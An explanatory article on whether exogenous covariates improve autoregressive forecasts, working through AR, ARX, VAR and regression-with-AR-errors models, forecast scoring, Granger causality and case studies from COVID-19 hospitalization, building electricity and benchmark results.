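# Do Exogenous Covariates Improve Autoregressive Forecasts?

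## Autoregressive models, covariates and how forecasts are compared

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the number of patients a country's hospitals admit each week. An autoregressive (AR) model forecasts a series using only its past values. An ARX model also uses one or more covariates, which are predictors other than the series itself, such as the weather, the number of searches for a word, or a calendar of holidays. The X stands for "exogenous", meaning that the model takes the covariates' values as given from outside. Whether covariates improve the forecasts varies between fields, and sometimes between two models of the same data.

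People infected with COVID-19 shed the virus into the sewers, often days before any of them is ill enough to need hospital care, so the amount of virus in wastewater should give early notice of next week's admissions. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel et al., 2025) tested this on data from June 2022 to the end of 2023. It compared seven-day-ahead forecasts of the national hospitalization rate made from past rates alone with forecasts that also used the viral load from sewage plants. The best model's average error was 4.76% without the wastewater data and 5.42% with it. The wastewater data did not appear to help, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (3.79 to 5.72 and 4.15 to 6.70), so the result doesn't show that adding the data made the forecasts worse.

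Yet the two series moved closely together. Their rank correlation, which measures how consistently two series are high and low at the same times, was 0.81. Comparing each wastewater reading with the hospitalization rate eight days later raised it to 0.86. The wastewater signal seemed to run about a week ahead of hospitalizations, but it did not improve the best forecast.

### Forecasting a series from its own past

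An autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p), has the form

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ

where yₜ is the value at time t, c is a constant, the φs are coefficients that the forecaster estimates from past data, and eₜ is a random shock with mean zero that has no correlation with earlier shocks. The past values on the right-hand side are the lags. The textbook chapter *Autoregressive models* describes the result as a regression of the variable against itself.

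Suppose an AR(1) model of weekly admissions has c = 20 and φ₁ = 0.8, and hospitals admitted 150 patients this week. Next week's shock is unknown but has an expected value of zero, so next week's forecast is 20 + 0.8 × 150 = 140. The forecast for the week after uses 140 in place of next week's actual figure, which is not yet known, and gives 20 + 0.8 × 140 = 132. The third week's forecast is 125.6. The forecasts approach the long-run mean, c/(1 − φ₁) = 100, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

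An AR model uses only lagged dependence, which is the dependence of the current value on earlier ones. When φ₁ is close to 1, the gap to the mean closes slowly and the latest observation stays informative for many weeks, while a φ₁ close to 0 makes the forecast little better than the mean. Errors also grow with the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast is). If each shock has variance σ², the one-week forecast above has error variance σ² and the two-week forecast has 1.64σ², because 0.8 of the first week's shock carries over into the second and adds 0.8²σ² = 0.64σ².

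The German team's best model was an autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model. It predicts from past values and its own past errors, and it can work with changes between consecutive values instead of the values themselves. It uses no data from outside the series, so it counts as an autoregressive model in a comparison with models that use covariates.

### Three ways to add a covariate

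The simplest ARX model puts one covariate x next to one lag:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + bxₜ + eₜ

A forecaster who expects a delayed effect uses xₜ₋₁ or an earlier value in place of xₜ. Either way, the covariate's effect continues after the covariate returns to normal. Suppose b = 10, φ₁ = 0.8 and x rises by one unit for a single week. Admissions rise by 10 that week and are still 8 higher the next, because the model carries 80% of each week's increase into the next. The later increases are 6.4, 5.1 and so on, for a total of 50 extra admissions. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Autoregressive moving-average model with exogenous inputs*, describe the same effect with sunshine and happiness. Yesterday's sunshine affects today's mood through yesterday's mood, and the size of this indirect effect is b × φ₁.

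A regression with autoregressive errors looks similar and behaves differently:

yₜ = β₀ + βxₜ + nₜ, with nₜ = φ₁nₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here the lagged dependence sits in nₜ, the part of y that the covariate leaves unexplained. If β = 10, the same one-week rise in x adds 10 admissions in that week and none afterwards. Substituting the second equation into the first shows how the two forms relate:

yₜ = (1 − φ₁)β₀ + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + βxₜ − φ₁βxₜ₋₁ + eₜ

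A regression with autoregressive errors can be rewritten as an ARX model with one more lag of the covariate, whose coefficient exactly cancels the carry-over. The choice between the two forms is therefore an assumption about whether the covariate's effect carries over to later periods. A public holiday that empties clinics for a day and has no later effect fits the regression with autoregressive errors, while an event that infects people who then infect others fits ARX better. Hamaker and Mulder (2026) point out in *Dynamic regression* that the two forms coincide when there is no autoregression or when the covariate is time or a polynomial in time.

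A model's name doesn't reliably identify which form was fitted. R-bloggers' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010) notes that R's standard arima() function fits a regression with ARIMA errors, although many users would expect an ARIMA equation with a covariate term added. The post favors the regression form because its coefficient has the usual meaning, but considers the two about equally good for forecasting.

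A vector autoregression (VAR) goes further and models the covariate as well. With admissions h, viral activity in wastewater v and one lag, it consists of two equations:

hₜ = c₁ + a₁₁hₜ₋₁ + a₁₂vₜ₋₁ + e₁ₜ

vₜ = c₂ + a₂₁hₜ₋₁ + a₂₂vₜ₋₁ + e₂ₜ

The first line alone is an ARX model with a lagged covariate. The second line forecasts the wastewater signal, and the first line needs those forecasts for horizons beyond one step. The second line also allows admissions to predict wastewater, so wastewater is no longer exogenous in a VAR. The drawback is a second set of coefficients to estimate.

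Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, ran all these kinds of model on COVID-19 admissions in Virginia between October 2021 and December 2023: ARIMA, ARIMA with wastewater as an exogenous predictor (ARIMAX), and a VAR with two lags. ARIMAX and the VAR used a smoothed version of the wastewater signal. Added up over 420 forecasts, the 95% intervals for four weeks ahead contained the actual figure 51% of the time for ARIMA, 43% for ARIMAX and 71% for the VAR. Compared with ARIMA, coverage was worse in ARIMAX and better in the VAR, though both used the same covariate, and all three models fell well short of 95%.

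### Covariates known in advance and covariates known only so far

How a covariate can be used depends largely on when the forecaster learns its value. A known-future covariate, such as public holidays or school term dates, has values for the forecast period that are available in advance. A past-only covariate, such as a wastewater reading, is known only up to the time of the forecast. Measured weather is also past-only, but forecasters can use weather forecasts for the period ahead.

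With a past-only covariate, the forecaster has to work around the missing future values. One way is to use a lag at least as long as the horizon. Radermacher and colleagues did this in their linear regression by shifting the wastewater series seven days, so that this week's readings could be used to forecast next week's admissions. Another way is to forecast the covariate first and feed the result into the model, as Adiga and colleagues did for their ARIMAX, but the errors of the first forecast then pass into the second.

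Some tests avoid the problem by giving the model the covariate's actual later values. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* calls the result an ex-post forecast, which is useful for studying how a model behaves. An ex-ante forecast uses only information available at the time. For a past-only covariate, an ex-post test overstates the ARX model's accuracy, since no forecaster could have had those later values.

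### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts have to be compared on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the models, which is called an out-of-sample test. The AR model is nested in the ARX model, meaning that setting the covariate's coefficient to zero turns ARX into AR. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors on the fitting data, and it can always set the covariate's coefficient to zero. The ARX model therefore always fits that data at least as well as the AR model, and even a column of random numbers will improve the fit slightly.

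The German study followed the usual procedure. The researchers fitted the ARIMA models to 70 days of data, forecast the next seven days, then moved both windows forward a week and repeated the process, which gave 68 test periods. A stricter version also uses vintage data, which are the figures available on each forecast day, before later revisions.

The most common measure for single-number forecasts is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. Squaring gives large misses more weight. A model that misses by 6 three times in a row has an MSFE of 36. A model that is exactly right twice and then misses by 12 has an MSFE of 48, although its average miss is smaller (4 against 6). The MSFE and the average miss can therefore rank the same two models differently. Radermacher and colleagues' percentage error is a third measure.

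Epidemiologists mostly want a range as well as a number, and for this they use the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for forecasts of the pandemic. It builds on the interval score. For a central prediction interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is the width u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which y falls outside. The WIS combines this for K intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

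WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

For example, a forecast might have a median of 140 patients and a single 80% interval from 110 to 170, so α = 0.2. If 160 patients arrive, the interval score is 60, the width of the interval, and the WIS is (10 + 6)/1.5 ≈ 10.7. If 190 arrive, the interval score is 60 + 10 × 20 = 260 and the WIS is (25 + 26)/1.5 = 34. Lower scores are better, and the WIS has the same units as the data. With no intervals, it is the absolute error of the median. The score is also "proper": forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than what they believe. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams, scores a median and eleven intervals. Bracher and colleagues advise looking at average scores separately for each horizon, because long horizons tend to produce larger and more variable scores that can dominate an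 overall average.

A skill score turns any such measure into a comparison. It is the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than that of a simple reference forecast, for instance one that repeats the last observed value:

skill = 100 × (1 − error of the model / error of the reference)

A model with an MSFE of 40 has a skill of 20% against a reference with an MSFE of 50. An ARX model can have high skill against a "same as last week" forecast even when its covariate contributes nothing, because an AR model would have done just as well. To measure the covariate's contribution, the reference has to be the AR model. On that basis, the German ARIMA model with wastewater has a skill of about −14%.

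### Granger causality, and why correlation does not establish it

*Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) gave the standard definition of a useful covariate. It compares the error variance of the best possible forecast of a series from its own past with the error variance when a second series' past is also available. If including the second series' past reduces the error variance, the second series "causes" the first. In an ARX model with lagged covariates, this means that at least one of the covariate's coefficients is not zero. The usual test has the null hypothesis that all of them are zero, and rejects this if the ARX model fits significantly better than the AR model nested inside it.

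This property is now called Granger causality, and it concerns only prediction. Suppose wastewater measurements track the number of new infections with some noise, and hospital admissions follow infections a week later with noise of their own. Wastewater then Granger-causes admissions, even though filtering the sewage would not reduce them. Granger called this kind of result spurious causality and attributed it to omitting a relevant series (here, new infections) from the analysis. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, likewise holds that predictive causality does not imply structural causality without further assumptions. This is not a problem for forecasting, where a covariate that predicts well is useful whether or not it is a cause.

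A covariate can correlate strongly with the target without improving the forecast, because it has to add information that the target's own past doesn't already provide. Suppose admissions follow the AR(1) model above, and the covariate is this week's admissions plus independent measurement noise with a quarter of the variance of admissions. The covariate's correlation is 0.89 with this week's admissions and 0.72 with next week's. But a forecaster who already knows this week's admissions gains nothing from a noisy copy of them, so the best forecast is 20 + 0.8yₜ with or without the covariate.

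A covariate that is only weakly correlated with the target can also improve forecasts substantially. Suppose a series has φ₁ = 0.95, and half the variance of its weekly shocks comes from a white-noise covariate that the forecaster observes a week ahead. The covariate's correlation with the target is only 0.22, because most of the target's variation is the accumulated effect of old shocks. Including the covariate still halves the one-week MSFE.

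A lead in the correlations also does not establish that a covariate will improve forecasts. Hamaker and Mulder simulated a series in which sunshine affected happiness only on the same day, with strong autocorrelation in both, and found that happiness correlated more strongly with the previous day's sunshine than with the same day's. A similar effect may explain the eight-day lead of wastewater over hospitalizations in Germany, although the confidence intervals were too wide to determine the length of that lead. Radermacher and colleagues suggest that wastewater data did not improve the forecasts because both series reflect the same infections, so the hospitalization rate already contained most of the useful information.

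### The comparison that answers the question

The question about any covariate can now be put exactly. Does the fitted ARX model forecast new data better than the fitted AR model? With ŷ for a forecast made at time T with estimated coefficients, and h for the horizon, the ARX model wins if

E[(yₜ₊ₕ − ŷᴬᴿˣ)²] < E[(yₜ₊ₕ − ŷᴬᴿ)²], at t = T

or if the same inequality holds for the WIS. The word "fitted" separates this from Granger causality. Granger's definition concerns the best possible predictors, whose coefficients nobody knows. A forecaster estimates them from a limited sample, and the resulting error, called estimation noise, can outweigh the benefit of a covariate that does carry information.

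The choice of AR model also matters. In the German study, adding wastewater data lowered the average error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 8.54% to 6.62%, although the intervals overlap there too. The ARIMA model without wastewater had an average error of 4.76%. A study that tried only random forests might therefore have reported that wastewater improved forecasts, without showing that a better model did not need it. The Virginia result needs similar caution, because software chose the ARIMA model's lags afresh at each step while the VAR always had two. That may explain some of the difference in their performance, and an AR model with the same two lags, fitted to the same weeks, would give a cleaner comparison.

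## The case for relying on a series' own past

The German researchers suggested that wastewater data added little because past hospitalizations already reflected the same infections. Something similar happens whenever the causes behind a series change slowly. Rain helps mosquitoes breed and mosquitoes spread dengue, so this month's dengue cases reflect earlier rain. A forecast based only on past cases therefore uses information about rainfall, even without rainfall data.

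The strongest argument for autoregressive models is that a series' past values usually already contain the information a covariate would add. Those values reflect the combined effect of everything that has acted on the series, including causes nobody has measured or thought of, while a covariate covers only one of those causes. A covariate can improve the forecast only if it carries information that has not yet reached the series. An AR model also has fewer coefficients to estimate.

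### How lags absorb a covariate

A small model shows how much a covariate has left to add. Suppose the target y depends on its own last value and on a covariate x, which follows an autoregression of its own:

yₜ₊₁ = φyₜ + βxₜ + εₜ₊₁

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here x and the noise ε each have variance 1, and β = 0.5. The coefficient ρ measures how persistent x is. At ρ = 0, x takes a new random value every period, and at ρ = 0.99 it moves very little from one period to the next. The shocks u must have variance 1 − ρ² to keep the variance of x at 1.

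Suppose also that the forecaster knows all the coefficients. If she observes xₜ, her forecast is φyₜ + βxₜ. Her only error is the noise ε, so her MSFE is 1.

A forecaster who never sees x can still learn about it from past values of y. Subtracting φyₜ₋₁ from yₜ leaves βxₜ₋₁ + εₜ, a noisy measurement of last period's x. Earlier values of y give similar measurements of earlier values of x. If x is persistent, even old measurements are informative about its present value.

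Let P be the variance of xₜ that past y leaves unexplained. When a new value of y arrives, the measurement it contains lowers the forecaster's uncertainty about the last x from P to P/(β²P + 1). Then x moves on. Multiplying by ρ shrinks the remaining uncertainty by a factor of ρ², and the new shock adds 1 − ρ². After many periods the uncertainty settles at the level where the two steps balance:

P = ρ² × P/(β²P + 1) + 1 − ρ²

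The forecast error is the noise plus β times the error about x, so the MSFE from y's own past is 1 + β²P, where P is the variance of the error about x. With ρ = 0.9 and β² = 0.25, for example, P is 0.632. A new value of y lowers P to 0.546, and the movement of x raises it back to 0.81 × 0.546 + 0.19 = 0.632. The MSFE is then 1 + 0.25 × 0.632, or about 1.16.

| Persistence of x (ρ) | Unexplained variance of x (P) | MSFE from past y | MSFE with x | Reduction from adding x |
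|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.16 | 1 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 1 | 6% |

The effect of x on y is the same in every row, but the benefit of observing x falls from 20% to 6% as x becomes more persistent. The value of φ doesn't change this benefit, because the forecaster subtracts φyₜ₋₁ whatever its size.

The newest shock to x affects y only in the next period, so no past value of y contains it, and P cannot fall below 1 − ρ². A covariate with a large effect on y can therefore remain valuable even when it is persistent. If β is 2 instead of 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, forecasting from past y alone gives an MSFE of about 2.2, and observing x more than halves it.

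These figures assume that the forecaster uses the whole history of y optimally, but a single lag can do nearly as well. With φ = 0.5, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the best forecast from yₜ alone has an MSFE of 1.17, against 1.16 for the entire past. The coefficient on yₜ in the one-lag forecast is about 0.68, higher than φ because yₜ also carries information about x. When y is high, x has probably been high lately, and a persistent x is probably still high.

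### Distorted coefficients and good forecasts

Political scientists have argued about this inflated coefficient for more than two decades. Many of them routinely include a past value of y, which they call a lagged dependent variable, as a predictor in their regressions. Christopher Achen criticized this practice in a 2000 conference paper, *Why Lagged Dependent Variables Can Suppress the Explanatory Power of Other Independent Variables*. The paper was still unpublished when Beck and Katz (2011) responded to it in *Modeling Dynamics in Time-Series–Cross-Section Political Economy Data*, but it had been cited more than 300 times.

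The problem arises when the regression's errors are correlated over time, usually because the researcher has left out a persistent variable. The lag picks up that persistence, so its coefficient is too large and the coefficients of other persistent variables are too small.

The model above can reproduce this. Suppose y also depends on an unmeasured covariate, w, which is independent of x but has the same persistence (0.9) and the same effect on y (0.5). With φ = 0.5, regressing yₜ₊₁ on yₜ and xₜ in a very large sample gives coefficients of 0.67 on yₜ and 0.36 on xₜ, although the true value of each is 0.5. The estimated immediate effect of x is therefore more than a quarter too small.

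Keele and Kelly replied with simulations in *Dynamic Models for Dynamic Theories*. They measured how much bias a lagged dependent variable caused under a wide variety of circumstances and compared models that included one with several other time-series models. They concluded that the lag is inappropriate in some circumstances but remains suitable for the kind of dynamic theory that political scientists often test.

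Beck and Katz defended the lag more firmly. A regression's error term contains everything the researcher left out. Last year's y reflects the effects of last year's omitted variables, so including it nearly always reduces the correlation in the errors and often removes it. Achen had himself shown that the bias is proportional to the remaining correlation, so a small amount causes little bias. Beck and Katz also saw a benefit in the suppression, since a lag can stop a researcher from finding a large effect that does not exist. Wilkins (2017) argued in *To Lag or Not to Lag?* that the remedy is to add more lags of both y and x. He simulated the same kind of data that critics had used against lagged dependent variables and got much more accurate coefficients with the added lags.

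This dispute matters much less for forecasting than for explanation, where the researcher wants to know the coefficient on x. The regression with the distorted coefficients of 0.67 and 0.36 has an MSFE of 1.18. Using the true coefficients, 0.5 for both, would give an MSFE of 1.25, because they do nothing to make up for the missing w. The distorted coefficients do better because they let yₜ and xₜ partly stand in for w. They would, however, mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of deliberately changing x.

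A covariate's importance as a cause is therefore a poor guide to its value in a forecast. In this example, x and w are equally strong causes of y, but a forecaster with a good AR model could omit either with only a modest loss of accuracy.

### Tourism and breeding birds

Economists usually explain tourist numbers by such things as prices and output, which makes tourism a natural test of covariates. In *The tourism forecasting competition*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series. Methods that used only a series' own past gave more accurate forecasts than methods that added explanatory variables. On the yearly series, the researchers found it hard to beat even a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value.

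The result fits the derivation, since incomes and prices in tourists' home countries tend to change slowly, and past arrivals already reflect them. Another possible reason is that a forecaster has to predict next year's economy first, and those errors carry over. So the competition is good evidence against the economic models that tourism researchers normally use, but weaker evidence against covariates whose future values are known, such as the date of a major sporting event.

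Ecologists Harris, Taylor and White ran a similar test on birds in *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices* (2018). They compared six ways to forecast species richness, the number of species present at a site. Some used only each site's past counts, and others used environmental data such as climate. The team fitted the models using only earlier data, forecast ten past years at 1,237 sites across the continental United States, and checked the forecasts against observers' counts.

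All six models explained more than half of the variance in species richness, but none consistently beat a baseline that predicted the same richness at a site every year. This happens because most sites differ from each other far more than they change over time. Climate can help explain why one site has twice as many species as another, but the site's own average already includes that difference. Elevation is the extreme case because it never changes, so it adds almost nothing once a forecaster knows how many species a site usually has.

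The constant baseline is not strictly an autoregressive model, because it averages past values without regard to their order. Not every simple forecast did well. The naive forecast, which carries the latest count forward, gave poor estimates of uncertainty, and it did worse relative to other models once the team took this into account.

### Leaving covariates out on purpose

Some forecasters avoid covariates for practical reasons. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19 and influenza using ARIMA, the Holt-Winters method, which extrapolates a smoothed level and trend, and a model that fits a smooth curve called a spline. They chose methods that need no covariates because the relationship between a covariate and an epidemic can fluctuate during an outbreak. Many of the candidate covariates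 had also become unavailable. Suppliers of data on people's movements and mask wearing stopped publishing much of it in early 2022, less than halfway through the period covered by the team's COVID-19 forecasts, October 2020 to September 2023.

Gibson and colleagues added knowledge about epidemics instead. An epidemic has to slow down eventually because it runs out of people to infect, but an ordinary statistical model doesn't know this and tends to project growth past the peak. The researchers multiplied each forecast by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the predicted admissions add up:

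adjusted forecast = forecast × exp(−θ × sum of the forecasts)

The adjustment has one coefficient, θ, which the researchers estimated by checking how well the adjusted forecasts would have done on earlier data. If θ is 0, the forecast does not change.

The adjustment lowered the average error on COVID-19 admissions by 10.0% for ARIMA, 12.5% for Holt-Winters and 8.2% for the spline model. For influenza, the improvement ranged from 17.6% to 23.2%. Most of the benefit came around the peaks. During the first Omicron wave, from January to March 2022, the improvement for COVID-19 ranged from 19.0% to 23.3%. Away from the peaks the adjustment helped little, and the spline model's one-week-ahead forecasts became 2.0% worse.

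Gibson and colleagues' results show that a forecaster can sometimes improve a forecast substantially by making better use of the same series. They don't show that covariates would have failed, because the study compared each model with its own unadjusted version, not with a model that had covariates. The results still raise the standard for covariates, since a fair test would compare a covariate model with the adjusted ARIMA model, not the plain one.

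### A university building with and without covariates

The clearest recent example comes from a teaching building in Delft, in the Netherlands. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the building's hourly electricity consumption one day ahead, so that its operators can schedule heating and ventilation. The data run from September 2022 to March 2024. The researchers used 90 days to choose each model's settings and tested all the models on the last 57 days.

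The researchers had 30 covariates. Twenty-one described the calendar and the building's schedule, such as the hour, the day of the week, holidays, opening hours and examination weeks. Seven described the weather, and the other two were the building's own consumption 24 hours and one week earlier. The researchers excluded the number of people in the building and the room bookings because the final figures would not be available the day before.

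They tested three kinds of model with and without the covariates. Prophet fits a trend, daily and weekly cycles, and holiday effects. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence of past values. TimesFM 3.0, which Google Research released in August 2026, is a time-series foundation model. Its developers trained it in advance on a large collection of other series, and it can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. It needs the new series' recent history, and in this study it received a year of hourly readings.

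The table gives the average miss in kilowatt-hours (kWh) for each hour. The building used about 140 kWh in an average hour.

| Model | Without covariates | With covariates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 30.22 | 24.91 | −5.31 |
| LSTM | 30.84 | 30.07 | −0.77 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | 20.01 | 19.97 | −0.04 |

Covariates reduced Prophet's error by 18% and hardly changed that of TimesFM. Vasulkar and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how well a model already uses the series' history, and the results support this. Without covariates, TimesFM's error was almost 5 kWh lower than Prophet's with all of them. It was also nearly 11 kWh lower than that of the LSTM, which also used only past consumption. Choosing TimesFM over the LSTM made about twice as much difference as adding covariates to Prophet.

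Even Prophet's gain of 5.31 kWh may not come entirely from outside information. Prophet doesn't use recent values as lags, but the covariates included two lags of consumption. These gave it yesterday's and last week's values, which an autoregressive model would already have had. The study did not measure the effects of the calendar, the weather and the lags separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the lags.

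The 0.04 kWh difference for TimesFM is too small to matter, and its 95% interval, −2.7 to 2.1 kWh, leaves open whether covariates helped or hurt on average. The test also slightly favored covariates, because the models received the weather that actually occurred on the day they were forecasting. In a separate comparison that used archived weather forecasts instead, the average error rose to 20.14 kWh, a little worse than TimesFM without covariates. The version without covariates was also more accurate during the 90 days used for choosing settings, with an average error of 19.37 kWh versus 19.98 kWh with covariates.

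The averages hide a large difference between kinds of day, however. The weekend figures in this table are calculated from the study's other averages.

| Test days | TimesFM 3.0 without covariates | TimesFM 3.0 with covariates |
|---|---|---|
| 34 workdays | 16.65 | 18.85 |
| 12 weekend days | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| 11 holidays | 34.40 | 24.76 |

The covariates lowered the average miss by 9.6 kWh, or 28%, on holidays but raised it by a little over 2 kWh on the other 46 days. These small losses almost exactly canceled the large holiday gains, leaving an overall difference of 0.04. The losses may have occurred because the history already contains nearly everything useful on a routine day, so adding 28 covariates to two repeated lags mostly adds noise.

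The holiday result fits the derivation. The building used an average of 176 kWh an hour on workdays and 88 on holidays, and it is hard to tell from Thursday's readings that it will be closed on Friday. The closure is like the newest shock to x, which has not yet affected y and so does not appear in y's past. The university's calendar lists holidays well in advance. The evidence is thin, since the test included only 11 holidays in one building and the researchers did not test the differences between kinds of day for statistical significance, but the gain is large and has an obvious explanation.

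Some covariate models also avoided large misses better than TimesFM did. The researchers refitted XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, every day and gave it the same 30 covariates. Its average miss on weekends and holidays was 21.81 kWh, almost the same as the 21.63 kWh of TimesFM with covariates. But its root mean squared error (the square root of the MSFE) was 29.50 kWh, compared with 35.63 kWh for TimesFM with covariates and 42.75 kWh for TimesFM without them.

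Because holidays are known in advance, an operator could use TimesFM with covariates on holidays and without them on other days. On this test, which had 11 holidays and 46 other days, that would have given an average error of about 18.2 kWh, compared with roughly 20 for either version alone. The 18.2 figure is optimistic because the rule was chosen using the same days it was scored on.

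## The case for adding covariates

In the Delft building study, covariates clearly helped TimesFM only on holidays, which the building's past consumption could not reveal.

The strongest argument for covariates is that they can carry information about events that have not yet affected the series. A shop may already have decided to cut a price on Friday, or a meteorologist may expect cloud tomorrow afternoon. No autoregressive model can recover this information from past values of the series, because lags reflect a covariate only after it has acted on the series.

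Regular cycles are an exception. A forecast for a shop that closes every Sunday needs no covariate for the closures, since a seven-day lag already captures them. Easter does need one, because its date moves within a range of five weeks, so last year's figures for the same date will usually mislead.

### A one-day promotion

Suppose a shop's daily sales of a product follow an AR(1) model with c = 20 and φ = 0.8, and so settle at 100 units a day. A one-day promotion adds 50 units, and demand returns to normal the next day. The table leaves out the random shocks and compares three models, all with the correct coefficients. The ARX model adds 50 units to the AR equation on promotion days.

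| Day | Actual sales | AR forecast | ARX forecast | Regression with autoregressive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promotion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Promotion | 150 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| One day after | 100 | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| Two days after | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The AR model's forecast is 50 units too low on the day of the promotion. The model then carries 80% of those extra 50 units into the next day's forecast, which is 40 units too high.

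The ARX model forecasts the promotion day correctly but makes the same error as the AR model the day after. The regression with autoregressive errors gets both days right because it does not carry the promotion's effect over to the next day. The ARX model would match it if it included yesterday's promotion as an extra term with a coefficient of −40. Without that term, it gets only part of the benefit. The squared errors over the two days add up to 4,100 for the AR model, 1,600 for the simple ARX model and zero for the regression.

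Promotions also damage the AR model's forecasts for ordinary days. Suppose the shop runs this promotion on a random one day in ten, and the daily shocks have a variance of 36. An AR(1) model fitted to a long history of these sales gets a φ of about 0.25 instead of 0.8, because the promotions cause large jumps in sales that last only one day. The model's MSFE on an ordinary day that follows another ordinary day is about 81, compared with 36 for the regression that includes the promotions. Adding more lags would close part of this gap. The forecaster could also remove the promotions from the history by hand, but she would need a list of their dates, which is the covariate itself.

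### Knowing tomorrow's value

A list of past promotions would not have prevented the 50-unit miss. The forecaster needs to know about tomorrow's, and a variant of the earlier two-equation model shows how much this matters. Suppose y responds to x at once instead of one period later:

yₜ₊₁ = φyₜ + βxₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₁

As before, β = 0.5, and x and the noise each have variance 1. A forecaster who uses only past values of y has the same MSFE as in the earlier table. If she also observes x up to today, her best forecast of tomorrow's x is ρxₜ, which has an error variance of 1 − ρ², so her MSFE is 1 + β²(1 − ρ²). If she knows tomorrow's x, her MSFE is 1, the variance of the noise.

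| Persistence of x (ρ) | MSFE from past y | MSFE with x up to today | MSFE with tomorrow's x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.005 | 1 |

When x takes a new random value every day, its past values don't help the forecast, but knowing its future value lowers the MSFE by 20%. When x barely changes from day to day, today's value is almost as useful as tomorrow's, but neither improves the forecast much once the past of y is included. Holidays and promotions are close to the first row, while a wastewater signal, which changes slowly, is closer to the last two. The derivation therefore implies that known-future covariates will usually help more than past-only ones.

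### Evidence from 42 forecasting tasks

Large benchmarks can show how often covariates help in practice. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks from 96 public datasets in fields such as energy, retail and health. Of these tasks, 42 include covariates that vary over time. The benchmark measures skill against a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. Its error measure is the scaled quantile loss, which is closely related to the WIS.

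The benchmark's creators ran two foundation models with and without the covariates. Amazon's Chronos-2 was pretrained on time series. TabPFN-TS adapts a model pretrained on millions of synthetic regression problems, each of which involves predicting one column of a table from the others. Several of the benchmark's creators also built Chronos-2, so they had an interest in showing that its covariate support works, but the gain from covariates was larger for TabPFN-TS.

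Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, repeated the comparison for their own foundation model, t0-alpha, and reported tasks with known-future covariates separately from tasks whose covariates are all past-only. The table gives skill in percent. Its rows on related series come from 35 fev-bench tasks with several target series, on which Shchur and colleagues compared forecasting each series alone with forecasting them jointly, using each series to help forecast the others. Toto is another foundation model that can forecast series jointly.

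| What the model received | Model | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All time-varying covariates | Chronos-2 | 42 | 40.9 | 47.0 | 6.1 |
| All time-varying covariates | TabPFN-TS | 42 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 8.4 |
| Known-future covariates | t0-alpha | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 6.3 |
| Past-only covariates | t0-alpha | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 2.7 |
| Related series | Chronos-2 | 35 | 54.4 | 55.0 | 0.6 |
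| Related series | Toto | 35 | 54.1 | 54.7 | 0.6 |

Adding covariates lowered Chronos-2's error from 59.1% to 53.0% of the reference forecast's error, a reduction of about 10%. For TabPFN-TS, the reduction was about 13%.

The order of the gains fits the derivation. Known-future covariates added 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 10.9), past-only covariates added 2.7 points (1.0 to 4.2), and related series added almost nothing. The future of a related series is unknown, as with a past-only covariate, and the causes that move it have often moved the target already. The comparison between 6.3 and 2.7 is rough because the figures come from different tasks, and their confidence intervals overlap.

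The choice of model mattered about as much as the covariates. Chronos-2 without covariates scored 40.9%, only 1.6 points below TabPFN-TS with them. The Delft results were similar. Still, the best scores on the 42 tasks came from models that used covariates. Meyer and colleagues report 48.2% for TimesFM 3.0 and 47.0% for Chronos-2, compared with 38.9% for the best version of Toto 2.0, which ignores covariates.

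### Large gains on a few tasks

The averages combine very different results. Covariates cut t0-alpha's error by 51% on German day-ahead electricity prices and by 43% on daily sales at Rossmann, a drugstore chain. But the error rose on 11 of the 30 tasks with known-future covariates, by as much as 15% on 15-minute electricity data with weather covariates.

By a rough calculation from the published averages, covariates lowered the average error over the 30 tasks by about 10%, but the reduction would have been between 6% and 7% without the two tasks where they helped most, the German prices and the daily Rossmann sales.

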